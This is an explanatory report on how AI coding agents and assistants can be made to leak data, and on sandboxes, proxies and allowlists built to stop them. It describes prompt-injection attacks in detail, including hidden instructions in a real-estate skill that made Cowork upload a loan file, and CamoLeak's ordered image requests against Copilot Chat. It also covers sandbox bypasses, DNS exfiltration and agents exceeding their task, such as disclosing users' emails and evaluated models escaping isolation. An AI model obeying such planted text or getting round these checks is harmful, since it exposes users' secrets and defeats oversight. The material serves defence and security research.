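Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well if the agent is rewriting the wrong file, since the developer can undo the change. It is much less useful against a leak, because a key can leave the machine in under a second and the developer can't undo that.

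Approval requests also had gaps in 2025, because the list of commands that Claude Code treats as safe and runs without asking was too broad. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package*, an attacker who could plant text in the model's context could get the program to read a file and send out its contents without asking for approval. Anthropic has since fixed this.

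### Fewer questions

On 20 October 2025 Anthropic released a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. Commands in the sandbox can run without approval because the operating system limits what they can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show that fewer secrets leaked. The figure also depends on the auto-allow setting, which runs sandboxed commands without asking the user for permission. With auto-allow off, the sandbox still restricts each command, but the user keeps getting permission requests.

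Auto mode, which Anthropic added later, relies on classifiers instead. Anthropic says it catches about 83% of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user asked for) before they run. The sandbox applies the same limits to every command inside it, so its protection doesn't depend on judging whether an action is sensible.

### One request, from command to server

When Claude runs a command that installs a package from npm, the installer needs to contact npm's registry but has no direct route to the network. On Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a separate network environment with no outside connection. On macOS, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to a proxy.

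The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox, where sandboxed commands can't easily tamper with it. Claude Code passes the proxy's address to programs through environment variables. The installer reads these variables and sends the proxy a request to connect to the registry's hostname. The proxy compares that hostname with the user's lists of allowed and denied domains.

The list of allowed domains starts empty. The permission mode, which controls how Claude Code gets approval for actions, determines what happens to a host on neither list.

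| Host and settings | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| On the denied list | Refuses in every mode |
| On the allowed list | Forwards the connection |
| On neither list, Manual mode | Holds the connection while the user decides |
| On neither list, auto mode | Refuses unless the classifier approved that host for that command |
| On neither list, approvals bypassed | Forwards the connection |
| On neither list, strict allowlist on | Refuses in every mode |

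Before connecting to an allowed host, the proxy looks up the host's address. The proxy refuses to connect if the hostname leads only to the developer's own machine or to certain other local addresses, including one where programs on cloud servers can often obtain temporary credentials. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the lookup returned. Unlike Codex's proxy, Claude Code's still allows connections to private addresses on an office network if the hostname is on the allowed list.

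The proxy then passes encrypted data back and forth without reading it, and the installer downloads the package. Any installation script in the package runs under the same limits as the command that started it. A malicious script that tries to upload the developer's keys to an unknown server has to go through the proxy. If it ignores the environment variables, it can't connect to anything outside.

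Legitimate programs such as most database drivers and the plain SSH program also ignore the variables, so they can't reach even an allowed host. A developer whose tests use a remote database may therefore have to run the test script outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises reviewing such a script each time, because Claude can edit it if it is in the project folder.

### The questions that remain

When the proxy holds a connection in Manual mode, the user has to approve or refuse the host. Judging a single name is easier than judging whether a long shell command is safe, but the user can still be fooled, because an attacker can register a name that looks like a package server. If the user answers "Yes", any later command can connect to that host for the rest of the session.

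Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" normally saves the permission in the project's local settings file, the one that Apiiro found on GitHub. A saved host is less dangerous than a saved command because it usually contains only a name. But the saved rule also lets Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages visit that host.

In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. Permission lasts only until the command finishes, so approving a package registry for an installation doesn't let the next command contact it. The classifier could still make a mistake, particularly if a project's documentation gives a plausible reason to contact an attacker's host.

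A company can avoid these decisions by turning on the strict allowlist. With it on, the proxy would have blocked the upload in Anthropic's pasted-prompt exercise, provided the outside address wasn't on the list. But a developer would have to add each new package source in advance, or the installation would fail.

### Why file and network limits depend on each other

If the sandbox limited only file access, a command could still send out anything it could read. The default file limits mostly restrict writing. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, by default sandboxed commands can read most files on the machine, including SSH keys and the AWS credentials file, and they inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables.

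Users can hide particular files and variables from sandboxed commands, but they have to list them themselves because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials. Codex's local sandbox also gives commands broad read access. In both products, the network limit is therefore the main protection against a shell command leaking a key.

Network limits alone fail more slowly, because a command can change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, as with the altered formatting tool in OpenAI's example. The file could be a shell's startup file or the settings file that lists the helper programs Claude Code should start.

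Claude Code allows writing only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It also protects certain files inside the project, such as its own settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. The user can't exempt one of these files without turning off all the file limits.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in this protection that let malicious code in the sandbox arrange for commands to run outside it the next time Claude Code started. Those commands would have had the user's full access, so the network filter would not have applied to them. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

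Users of version 2.1.216 or later can turn off the file limits and keep the network filter. Anthropic intends this for people who mainly care where commands connect, and warns that a command could then change files to give itself more access on a later run. A project's own settings can't turn off the file limits, so downloading a hostile repository isn't enough to remove them.

### What runs outside the sandbox

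The sandbox is off by default, so no proxy filters shell commands until the developer turns it on. Codex, by contrast, blocks network access for local commands by default. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows but works in WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead.

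The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so hiding a credentials file from shell commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Once the file's contents are in its context, Claude could put them in a URL, and the page-fetching tool would request that URL without checking the sandbox's list of domains.

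Hooks, the commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set moments such as the beginning of a session, also run outside the sandbox. So do local MCP servers, which have the user's full access. For example, a database server added as an MCP tool can open any connection the user can, even if shell commands are limited to a strict list of domains.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, security researchers reported three flaws that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the clearest case, a hook in a repository's settings could run an attacker's command when a developer opened the repository just to review someone's changes. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to decide whether to trust the folder before it reads such settings.

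When the proxy blocks a connection, Claude Code reports the blocked host to the model, which may then retry the command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user normally has to approve the retry, but a rule that already permits the command also covers the retry. For example, if a user has permanently allowed every use of curl, a common download program, curl can also run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

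An approval given to save time can therefore let a command bypass the network filter. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can lead to a command running outside the sandbox. Users can stop Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox, but any commands they have put on a separate exclusion list will still run there.

Excluding a command from the sandbox affects only commands that Claude sends directly. Anthropic suggests excluding GitHub's command-line tool on macOS if it can't verify encrypted connections from inside the sandbox. Claude could then run the tool outside the sandbox with the user's stored GitHub login. The installation script in the poisoned Nx packages called the same tool, but it would have stayed in the sandbox. Planted instructions that got Claude to call the tool directly would have done more damage.

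A project's settings file can loosen some of these limits too, unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. For a boundary that also covers hooks, MCP servers and built-in tools, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the open-source software on which it built the sandbox. That boundary still has to let Claude Code reach the model provider.

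### What the proxy can't see

The proxy checks only hostnames, so if GitHub is allowed, an upload of keys gets through just as an ordinary push does. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data leak.

A more ordinary example became public in autumn 2026. Claude Code had been giving users' personal email addresses, without asking them, to websites that ask automated programs to identify themselves with a contact address. Clubic's *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs* reports that one developer found 15 such disclosures across four projects between August and October. Many went to US government sites for financial data and statistics, and a developer working with those data would want to allow access to these sites.

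Anthropic had given the model the email address so that it would not invent names when crediting the author of a file. On 3 November, Anthropic released version 2.1.317, which tries to catch commands that would disclose the address. An email address is personal information and does not grant access as a key does, but a key could be sent in the same part of a request. A filter that checks only hostnames would have forwarded either.

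Anthropic says code in the sandbox may also be able to use domain fronting to reach hosts that aren't on the list. Many websites share the same servers, so a program can give one site's name when it opens a connection and ask for another inside the encrypted request, and the proxy would read only the first name.

A company that needs more protection can replace the proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic. The programs in the sandbox then have to trust the company's certificate, and the new proxy can read every password that passes through it. Claude Code's own lists and approval prompts no longer apply to traffic sent to the replacement, so the company has to rebuild them there. Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic itself, but it is meant for handling credentials and doesn't check content.

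### Two flaws in the filter

At the launch in October 2025, Anthropic wrote that the sandbox fully isolated even a successful prompt injection, so a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal SSH keys. That claim was too strong, because the sandbox already had two flaws. The first was that it didn't enforce network limits in one of the strictest configurations. The second let code in the sandbox reach a host that wasn't on the allowed list.

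| | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Present from | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2025 |
| Fix released | 26 November 2025 | 31 March 2026, according to Anthropic; April 2026, according to the researcher |
| Fixed version | 0.0.16 of the underlying sandbox software | Claude Code 2.1.88, according to Anthropic; 2.1.90, according to the researcher |
| Public advisory | 4 December 2025, for the underlying software | None for Claude Code |

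Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported the second flaw to Anthropic on 3 April 2026. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* reports that Guan listed versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89 as affected. Anthropic told SecurityWeek, for its article *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, that its own team had already found the problem, published the corrected code on 27 March and included it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate.

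The two accounts therefore disagree only about versions 2.1.88 and 2.1.89. Either way, the flaw lasted more than five months, and versions 2.1.90 and later have the fix. If Anthropic's dates are right, the company deserves credit for finding the flaw on its own, but that leaves open whether it should have told users.

Guan's main complaint is the lack of notice. Anthropic gave the second flaw no CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, and didn't mention it in the release notes. The first flaw has a number, CVE-2025-66479, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists it under the sandbox software, not Claude Code. Guan says most Claude Code users don't know that software by name.

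Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports this as the second time in five months that Anthropic had silently fixed such a flaw. "Silently" is a little unfair for the first fix, since a public advisory followed eight days later. It is fairer for the second, for which Anthropic points only to a public change in the code. Lyons also credits Guan with finding both flaws, but the advisory for the first thanks a different person for reporting it.

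Anthropic has issued advisories that name Claude Code for other sandbox flaws, including two that involved the file limits. One was fixed in version 2.1.2. The other, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), published on 21 April, allowed files to be written outside the project folder. It is hard to see why users should hear about those flaws and not about one that could send their keys to a stranger.

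Automatic updates install the fix for most users, but users still need a notice to learn that the filter used to be weaker than it looked. A team that had relied on the filter while running untrusted code might want to check its network logs and replace its keys. Companies that hold back updates for testing also need to know which ones are urgent.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the first flaw 1.8 out of 10, a low severity. That score would not have helped teams using the affected configuration much, because the flaw left them with no network limits at all.

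Anthropic concluded from the failures in its sandboxes that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. The operating system features that isolate programs have been attacked and repaired for years. The proxy is newer, and it has to interpret every hostname and setting exactly as the rest of the system does. That is a reason to limit which secrets are in the sandbox, even when the filter seems strict.

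### Why name lookups need the same filter

A DNS lookup can leak data because the query eventually reaches the domain's name server, where the domain's owner can record it. A program can therefore leak a secret by putting it in the name it looks up, even if a filter blocks the connection that would normally follow.

Each part of a hostname between two dots can contain up to 63 characters, so a 40-character key fits in a single lookup. Source code takes much longer. A whole name can have about 250 characters, and because DNS ignores the difference between capital and small letters, each character carries only about five bits of data. If 200 characters are available for data, one lookup carries about 125 bytes:

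1,000,000 ÷ 125 = 8,000 lookups

That is about 12 times the number of web requests needed to send the same megabyte in page addresses, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker stealing something as short as a password.

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine, had an allowlist that covered web connections but not name lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), published on 18 June. If the sandbox's network had an internet connection, its DNS server forwarded any name it received without checking the list. Docker told users, however, that the product blocked other kinds of connection and that all of an agent's communication had to pass through the proxy or stay in the sandbox.

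Code in the sandbox could therefore send data to an attacker's name server even when the user had permitted only a few trusted sites. Docker rated the flaw 5.7 out of 10 (medium) and fixed it in version 0.33.0. The first Claude Code flaw scored lower even though it let data out much faster, so the scores are a poor guide to how much data each flaw could leak.

Claude Code avoids this problem by keeping DNS lookups out of the sandbox. A command gives the hostname to the proxy, which checks its allowlist before looking up the address. If the proxy refuses an unknown name, no name server receives it. Anthropic says a program that tries its own lookup usually fails with an error, even if the host is on the allowlist. This may confuse developers, but answering such lookups without checking them would reopen the channel that Docker had to close.

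Checking both lookups and connections doesn't control what an approved server does with the data it receives. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR had found a way for an approved server to pass data from Vercel Sandbox to an unapproved server, and that Vercel did not yet have a fix.

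## Data sent out through permitted services: Claude Cowork and GitHub Copilot Chat

An agent's allowlist usually has to include the server that runs its model. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor used that server to steal files from Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. Cowork runs commands and edits files like a coding agent, but it is meant for office work by people who don't program.

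Anthropic didn't expect these users to judge shell commands, so it ran Cowork in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine could open the folder the user had chosen and almost nothing else on the user's computer. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, and a proxy blocked connections to most domains. The proxy allowed api.anthropic.com because Cowork needs to call Anthropic's models.

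### A stolen file and the attacker's own key

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploads a document from the internet that looks like a skill for real estate work but also contains instructions in type too small and pale for a reader to notice. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the skill, Claude reads these instructions. They tell it to upload the largest file to Anthropic's Files API, a storage service for developers, using an API key that the attacker put in the document.

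Because Claude used the attacker's key, the loan estimate went into the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

This attack used a key supplied by the attacker, whereas most attacks on coding agents try to steal one. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine therefore did not protect the files.

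PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the larger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after a user gave it a malicious guide to connecting two programs. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show only that the attacks were possible.

As with the pasted prompt, Anthropic says there was nothing anomalous for the model to catch, but an earlier report of the same flaw suggests that this is too strong. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger describes using the Files API in October 2025 to steal a user's last conversation from Claude's chat product, which can also run code. The attack worked on the first attempt. Claude then refused for some time, and a key in plain text seemed especially likely to trigger a refusal, but Rehberger eventually found a version that worked. Claude could evidently detect something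 wrong, though not reliably enough to protect the data.

The chat product's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list was api.anthropic.com. A user who kept the default would probably not have expected it to allow uploads to a stranger's account. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that closing it had been a mistake. The flaw had still not been fixed when Cowork launched.

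### What an allowlist entry permits

Cowork's allowlist proxy forwarded the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic writes both that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and that its own proxy was the piece that failed. Both descriptions are fair, since the proxy applied its rule correctly but the rule was too broad.

Allowing api.anthropic.com let Cowork query a model, as intended, but also let it upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of destinations that were safe to contact. It now suggests treating each entry as a capability grant, which permits every function an agent can reach at that domain.

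Anyone adding a domain to an allowlist therefore has to consider what data a stranger with an account there could receive. This can change later, because a company can add a storage or messaging function to an existing domain. Every allowlist that includes the domain then permits the new function without anyone editing the list.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks certain headers (settings sent at the start of a web request) that could make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address.

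Rehberger had proposed much the same thing in October, that the sandbox should be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported on 16 January that Anthropic was already deploying updates to the virtual machine.

Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program. The servers accept a request with the attacker's key as valid, and only the virtual machine has the information that the session belongs to someone else. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

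The fix also covers only Anthropic's API. If a company permits another service that accepts uploads, it needs a separate check for that service, which may not offer a token tied to one session.

### Private data in the order of image requests

GitHub Copilot Chat is an assistant on GitHub's website that answers questions about code. Omer Mayraz discovered a flaw in it, according to *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025). His own account, Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, says he found it in June 2025 and gives its severity as 9.6 out of 10, which counts as critical.

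Mayraz put instructions for Copilot in a pull request's description, using GitHub's hidden comments, which don't appear on the page. When someone asked Copilot to explain the pull request, the instructions entered its context. Copilot has the same permissions as the person asking, so it could also read that person's private repositories.

An attacker still had to get the private text out. If a chat reply includes an image, the browser requests it automatically, and data can leave in the image's address. GitHub had blocked this route by letting its pages load images only from its own domains. Images hosted elsewhere go through Camo, a GitHub service that fetches them and passes them on. GitHub cryptographically signs each Camo address when creating it, and Camo refuses any address without a valid signature. Copilot couldn't produce these signatures, so it couldn't create a working Camo address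 that contained stolen text.

But Mayraz created a set of properly signed image addresses in advance, one for each character. The hidden instructions got Copilot to include these images in its reply in an order that spelled out the private text. As the victim's browser loaded the reply, Camo fetched each image from Mayraz's server, whose log then contained the text. The images were invisible to the victim.

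With 64 possible images, each request carries six bits, enough for one letter or digit. A 40-character key takes 40 requests. A megabyte of source code would take about 1.3 million requests, or about 670 if the data could go in the addresses themselves. The method therefore suits short, valuable text. Mayraz used it to steal the description of an unpatched vulnerability from a private project, and the results of a search for Amazon cloud keys.

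Each of these requests was valid on its own. The signature proved that GitHub had created the address, but did not show why the browser was requesting that image at that moment. As in the attack that read secrets from Hugging Face's download counts, the information was in the choice of requests.

A filter around the agent would not have helped with CamoLeak, because the victim's browser sent the requests to GitHub, and a GitHub server then contacted Mayraz's server. Blocking Camo in the browser would have stopped the leak but also removed outside images from every project page on GitHub.

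GitHub turned off all images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025, which fixed the flaw. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) gives 8 October as the date of public disclosure. Turning off images is simpler and more certain than Anthropic's fix, which kept the function that the attacker had misused and checked whose account it served. It probably takes little away from users, since Copilot Chat mostly discusses code, but it doesn't affect other kinds of output. Mayraz had also got Copilot to recommend a malicious package, and to show a link that would leak private data if the user clicked it.

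### Registries and other places where anyone can publish

In PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), the firm applies the same reasoning to domains that developers commonly permit.

| Permitted domain | Why an agent needs it | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| npm's registry | To install JavaScript packages | Anyone with a free account can publish a package, so the agent could publish one containing private data |
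| GitHub | To download code | The agent could post the data in a public repository or a gist, a short shared text |
| Google Docs | To read company documents | The agent could fill in an attacker's online form |
| Any address under a cloud provider's domain | To reach one server or storage folder | Any customer of the provider, including an attacker, can create an address that matches |

Data can leave by these routes even if the services have no flaw. Agents have published screenshots on GitHub without an attacker's help, and Rehberger reached his own rented server through an entry on Codex's preset list. PromptArmor says an attacker could use the npm route but cites no theft that used it.

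Publishing to npm requires a token, but an attacker can supply one along with the instructions, just as PromptArmor supplied an API key to Cowork. An agent could therefore publish even from a sandbox that doesn't contain the developer's token. PromptArmor advises checking whether each domain accepts data from anyone who has a key.

The Google form gets around a limit on HTTP methods, even when the agent can reach only permitted sites. Google lets people create a link that already contains a form's answers, and PromptArmor says an agent can send data through such a link with a GET request.

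A company can prevent leaks through the public package registry by keeping agents off it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes whose network policy can send package requests to internal mirrors, which are copies of the registry, or to selected snapshots. An agent can't publish to a mirror that only serves downloads. But a mirror can't replace every service an agent needs, and some of Beam's traffic still reaches outside servers.

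### Darktrace's test of the provider's own storage

A model provider's storage can also help an attacker who has already broken into a company. Darktrace's *Living off the AI*, published on 12 November 2026, describes a laboratory test in which the security company's researchers controlled Claude Code remotely through Anthropic's services. An attacker would first have to compromise a developer's machine and steal the user's Claude credentials.

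According to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, the researchers communicated with Claude Code through memory stores, which are text files that Anthropic stores so that agents can keep information between sessions. Claude Code read each job from one file and wrote its results to another. Over nine jobs, it explored a simulated company network, found a working login and downloaded a 1 GB file. It then uploaded the file to the Files API in three pieces.

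At least one of those pieces must have been larger than 300 MB. A year earlier, Embrace The Red had reported a limit of 30 MB per upload, so by the time of Darktrace's test, the same allowlist entry evidently permitted much larger thefts.

All of the commands and stolen data passed through api.anthropic.com, the address Claude Code already uses to call its model. Darktrace says the method does not rely on a flaw in Anthropic's platform and that it has not seen attackers use it. An intruder with this much control would have other ways to steal a file, but the advantage of this one is that its traffic looks like a coding agent's.

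Checking that each request belongs to the user's account might not help either, because the intruder has the user's key. A credential with narrower access would help. An ordinary Anthropic API key gives access to memory stores, but OAuth credentials, which come from a login process, do not. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommends using OAuth where possible and otherwise keeping API keys short-lived and limited in scope.

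Darktrace also advises companies to compare an agent's activity with its usual behaviour. A sudden change in the ratio of data it sends to data it receives would be a warning sign. Darktrace sells products for this kind of monitoring, but the advice makes sense when there is no unfamiliar destination to block. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform. Bazalgette says OpenAI has a similar upload function, but the memory stores are specific to Anthropic.

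### Judging each request

The proxy in Cowork checks only for the session's token. A more general proxy can examine a request's method, full address and body (the data it carries). For example, an agent uses the same registry to install and publish packages but sends different kinds of request for each, so a rule can permit downloads and refuse everything else.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model with reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that works this way. Each sandbox has an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, followed by presets for common registries. The proxy blocks any request that no rule permits and immediately returns the reason, so that the tool fails instead of hanging. It can also run in an audit mode, which records what a policy would have blocked. This could help a company find legitimate requests that a new rule would break.

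The rules can change between setup and the agent's work, as in Codex's cloud service. Before the agent runs its first command, the proxy closes every connection opened under the setup rules. Otherwise, a program started during setup could keep sending data through an old connection.

Such rules take more work than a list of domains because they depend on the task. For machine learning tasks, *Avalon-M1* allows Python packages and model downloads but blocks datasets from the same model-sharing site, because an agent might download the solution instead of working it out.

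Encryption normally hides everything a request-level filter needs except the hostname. To read the rest, the proxy has to present its own certificate to the program in place of the destination's, decrypt and check the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs accept this only if they trust the authority that issued the certificate. For its sandboxes, the *Beam Model Technical Report* installed its own authority in the operating system's list of trusted authorities and in the separate lists that some programming languages keep. It also had to configure common package managers.

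Request-level filtering also depends on the proxy being the only way out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under evaluation in July 2026 reached the internet from an environment meant to isolate them from it.

A proxy that can read the body of a request can search it for secrets. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a proxy that scans addresses and up to 64 KiB of each body for private keys, common token formats and the values of secrets registered with the system. Registration lets the proxy detect a password someone made up, which the scanners in Apiiro's study missed because they had no format to look for. But the scan would miss a secret beyond the first 64 KiB of a body, and encoding can disguise a secret anywhere in the request. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, a 2026 paper, argues that inspection will miss encoded data in an ordinary-looking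 lookup unless the inspector understands what the request means.

### AgentBouncer's errors in both directions

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to make that kind of judgement. When one of the agent's tools tries to open a file, start a program or connect to the network, the operating system pauses the operation until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. Outbound connections must go through AgentBouncer's proxy, which decrypts web requests and submits the method, address and body of each request for a decision.

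A single coding task involves about 28,000 of these decisions, mostly for routine operations such as loading a system library. A fixed list of 60 permissions handles nearly all of them, and AgentBouncer reuses earlier decisions for most of the rest. The model makes only 7.8 decisions per task on average. It receives the user's request, the agent's explanation of its current step, the command and the operation in question. It must refuse anything unsafe, and the less necessary an operation seems, the more certain it must be that the operation is safe.

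Joos and Pradel tested 85 harmful goals, including stealing data and deleting system files. They delivered each in four ways: an instruction added to the task, a malicious tool, a planted script that the task told the agent to run, and a repository whose own code triggered the attack during testing. That made 340 attacks, each carried out while the agent was fixing a real software bug. The malicious tools and repositories caused harm during the agent's normal work.

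The table compares AgentBouncer with some of the alternatives. The last two columns come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Coding tasks completed | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | None |
| Handwritten rules for tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| A safety classifier for each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
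| A monitor that stops a program after a harmful action | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list alone | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

The fixed list alone stopped every attack, but it also kept the agent from saving its changes to the code. Adding the language model made the agent useful again but let 36 of the 340 attacks through.

Most of those 36 involved a step that wasn't clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Attacks succeeded twice as often when the attacker's text was in the user's task (14.12%) as when it wasn't (7.06%). AgentBouncer's model also reads the task, so a plausible excuse in the task can influence the model's decision. Joos and Pradel used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who wrote text specifically for AgentBouncer's model might succeed more often.

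In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer also wrongly denied at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls. If errors were independent, a task with 20 tool calls would have about a 50% chance of at least one wrongful denial. Only 0.25% of harmless calls failed, so on the same assumption the task would have about a 5% chance of a failed call. Most denials did little harm because the program could continue without the operation. For example, a command that lists files can show a user's numeric ID if it isn't allowed to look up the name.

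The agent completed about as many tasks with AgentBouncer as without it. With AgentBouncer, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost an extra $0.0036. The delay matters little when an agent works unattended, but a developer waiting for each answer would notice it.

AgentBouncer classified a connection to the attacker as safe in only 2 of 100 network attack cases. In one attack, it usually allowed a script to read a configuration file but always blocked the script from posting the contents to an unfamiliar telemetry site. However, the attack servers belonged to the researchers, and a site unrelated to the task is easier to recognise as suspicious than a service the agent needs.

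The Cowork upload would have been a harder test because it went to Anthropic's API, and its method, address and body could have matched those of a legitimate upload. The attacker's key was in a header, which AgentBouncer's proxy doesn't pass to the judging model, although the model might have received the key in the command that Claude ran.

Data encoded in the order of requests, as in CamoLeak, would be harder still to detect, because no single request contains anything suspicious. When AgentBouncer's model approves a read-only request, it can also approve every address that begins the same way, so the remaining requests in the sequence could pass without review.

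## Credentials kept outside the sandbox: Claude Code on the web and Docker Sandboxes

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is safer than relying on a filter that inspects requests, because the filter can miss a disguised secret. But an agent needs a key to push code or call its model. A credential proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real key to requests that pass through it. The agent can then use the key without holding it, and a malicious package that searches every file in the sandbox won't find it.

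Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, call the model provider's key a particularly puzzling case. The program that runs the agent needs this key for every call to the model, yet the developer has to hide it from that program. In March 2026, attackers tried to steal such keys through a poisoned release of LiteLLM, a library for calling models.

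### A Git push from Claude Code on the web

Anthropic released Claude Code on the web on 20 October 2025, the same day as its sandbox for local commands. Each session runs in its own cloud sandbox. Anthropic designed the service so that the user's Git credentials and signing keys (private keys that prove who made a commit) never enter the sandbox.

When the agent runs a Git push, Git connects to Anthropic's proxy instead of GitHub and authenticates with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose. The proxy checks the credential, then checks that the push is going to the right repository and to the branch configured for the session. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the push to GitHub. Otherwise, it blocks the push.

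Hostile code in the sandbox could copy the limited credential, but GitHub wouldn't accept it. At most, a thief could try to get the proxy to push to the same branch again.

Checking the destination also helps when nobody is trying to steal anything. If an agent tried to push screenshots to a new public repository, as in Glow's cases, this proxy would reject the push because the repository is the wrong one.

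The checks Anthropic describes cover where a push goes but not whether its files contain a password, so they would not have stopped the settings files that Apiiro found. The proxy also doesn't protect keys the user has stored as environment variables.

### An API call from Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes adds keys for a wider range of services. Its small virtual machines normally run on the developer's computer. The agent can open the project folder but not the developer's other files. Docker announced a cloud version in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026).

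According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the developer stores the API key in the operating system's keychain, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". When the agent calls its model, the request goes to a proxy on the developer's computer, outside the virtual machine. If the destination belongs to a service named in the agent's configuration, the proxy looks up the key, writes it into the request's authentication header and forwards the request.

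The proxy has to decrypt a request to change the header. It adds keys only to requests that use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and sends unencrypted requests without them. This prevents anyone on the network from reading the keys in transit.

In *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had*, Khan (2026) tried this with version 0.31.1 on a Mac. An agent repaired a broken software deployment in under five minutes and called Anthropic's model dozens of times. Khan then searched the sandbox's environment variables for anything that looked like a key and found nothing. The developer's SSH folder was also out of reach.

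Khan concludes that the agent could never see or copy the key. The test results are consistent with this, but the test covered only the places where keys are usually found, after an ordinary task with no attacker. Khan also came across the name-lookup flaw that Docker has since fixed.

SSH needs a different method because a private SSH key never travels over the network. The SSH program uses the key to sign a message, and the server checks the signature. Docker forwards these signing requests to a helper program on the developer's computer, so code in the sandbox can obtain signatures without reading the key. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”* covers an August 2026 blog post in which Docker acknowledges that hostile code can still use the key while the sandbox is running, although it can't take the key away.

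Some services repeat the request's headers in their error messages, so a key can also return to the sandbox in a reply. Users can define custom secrets for services that Docker doesn't support directly. When the proxy adds one of these secrets to a request, it searches the reply for the secret and masks it, even in some common encodings. Docker warns that this can fail, for example if the service splits the secret across several fields.

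Docker has also become stricter about where it inserts custom secrets. The August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said that the proxy would replace a placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request to an approved host. An agent could in principle have leaked the secret by putting the placeholder in a public comment. By December the proxy replaced placeholders only in certain headers.

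### CVE-2026-136998: a key sent to the wrong server

Docker packages agents and their settings in kits. A kit can name the services it needs keys for, the hosts that should receive those keys, and the hosts the sandbox may contact. Some kits come with the product, and others from third parties. The first time a developer runs a third-party kit, Docker is supposed to ask which keys the kit may use and which hosts may receive them. Docker saves the answers on the developer's computer.

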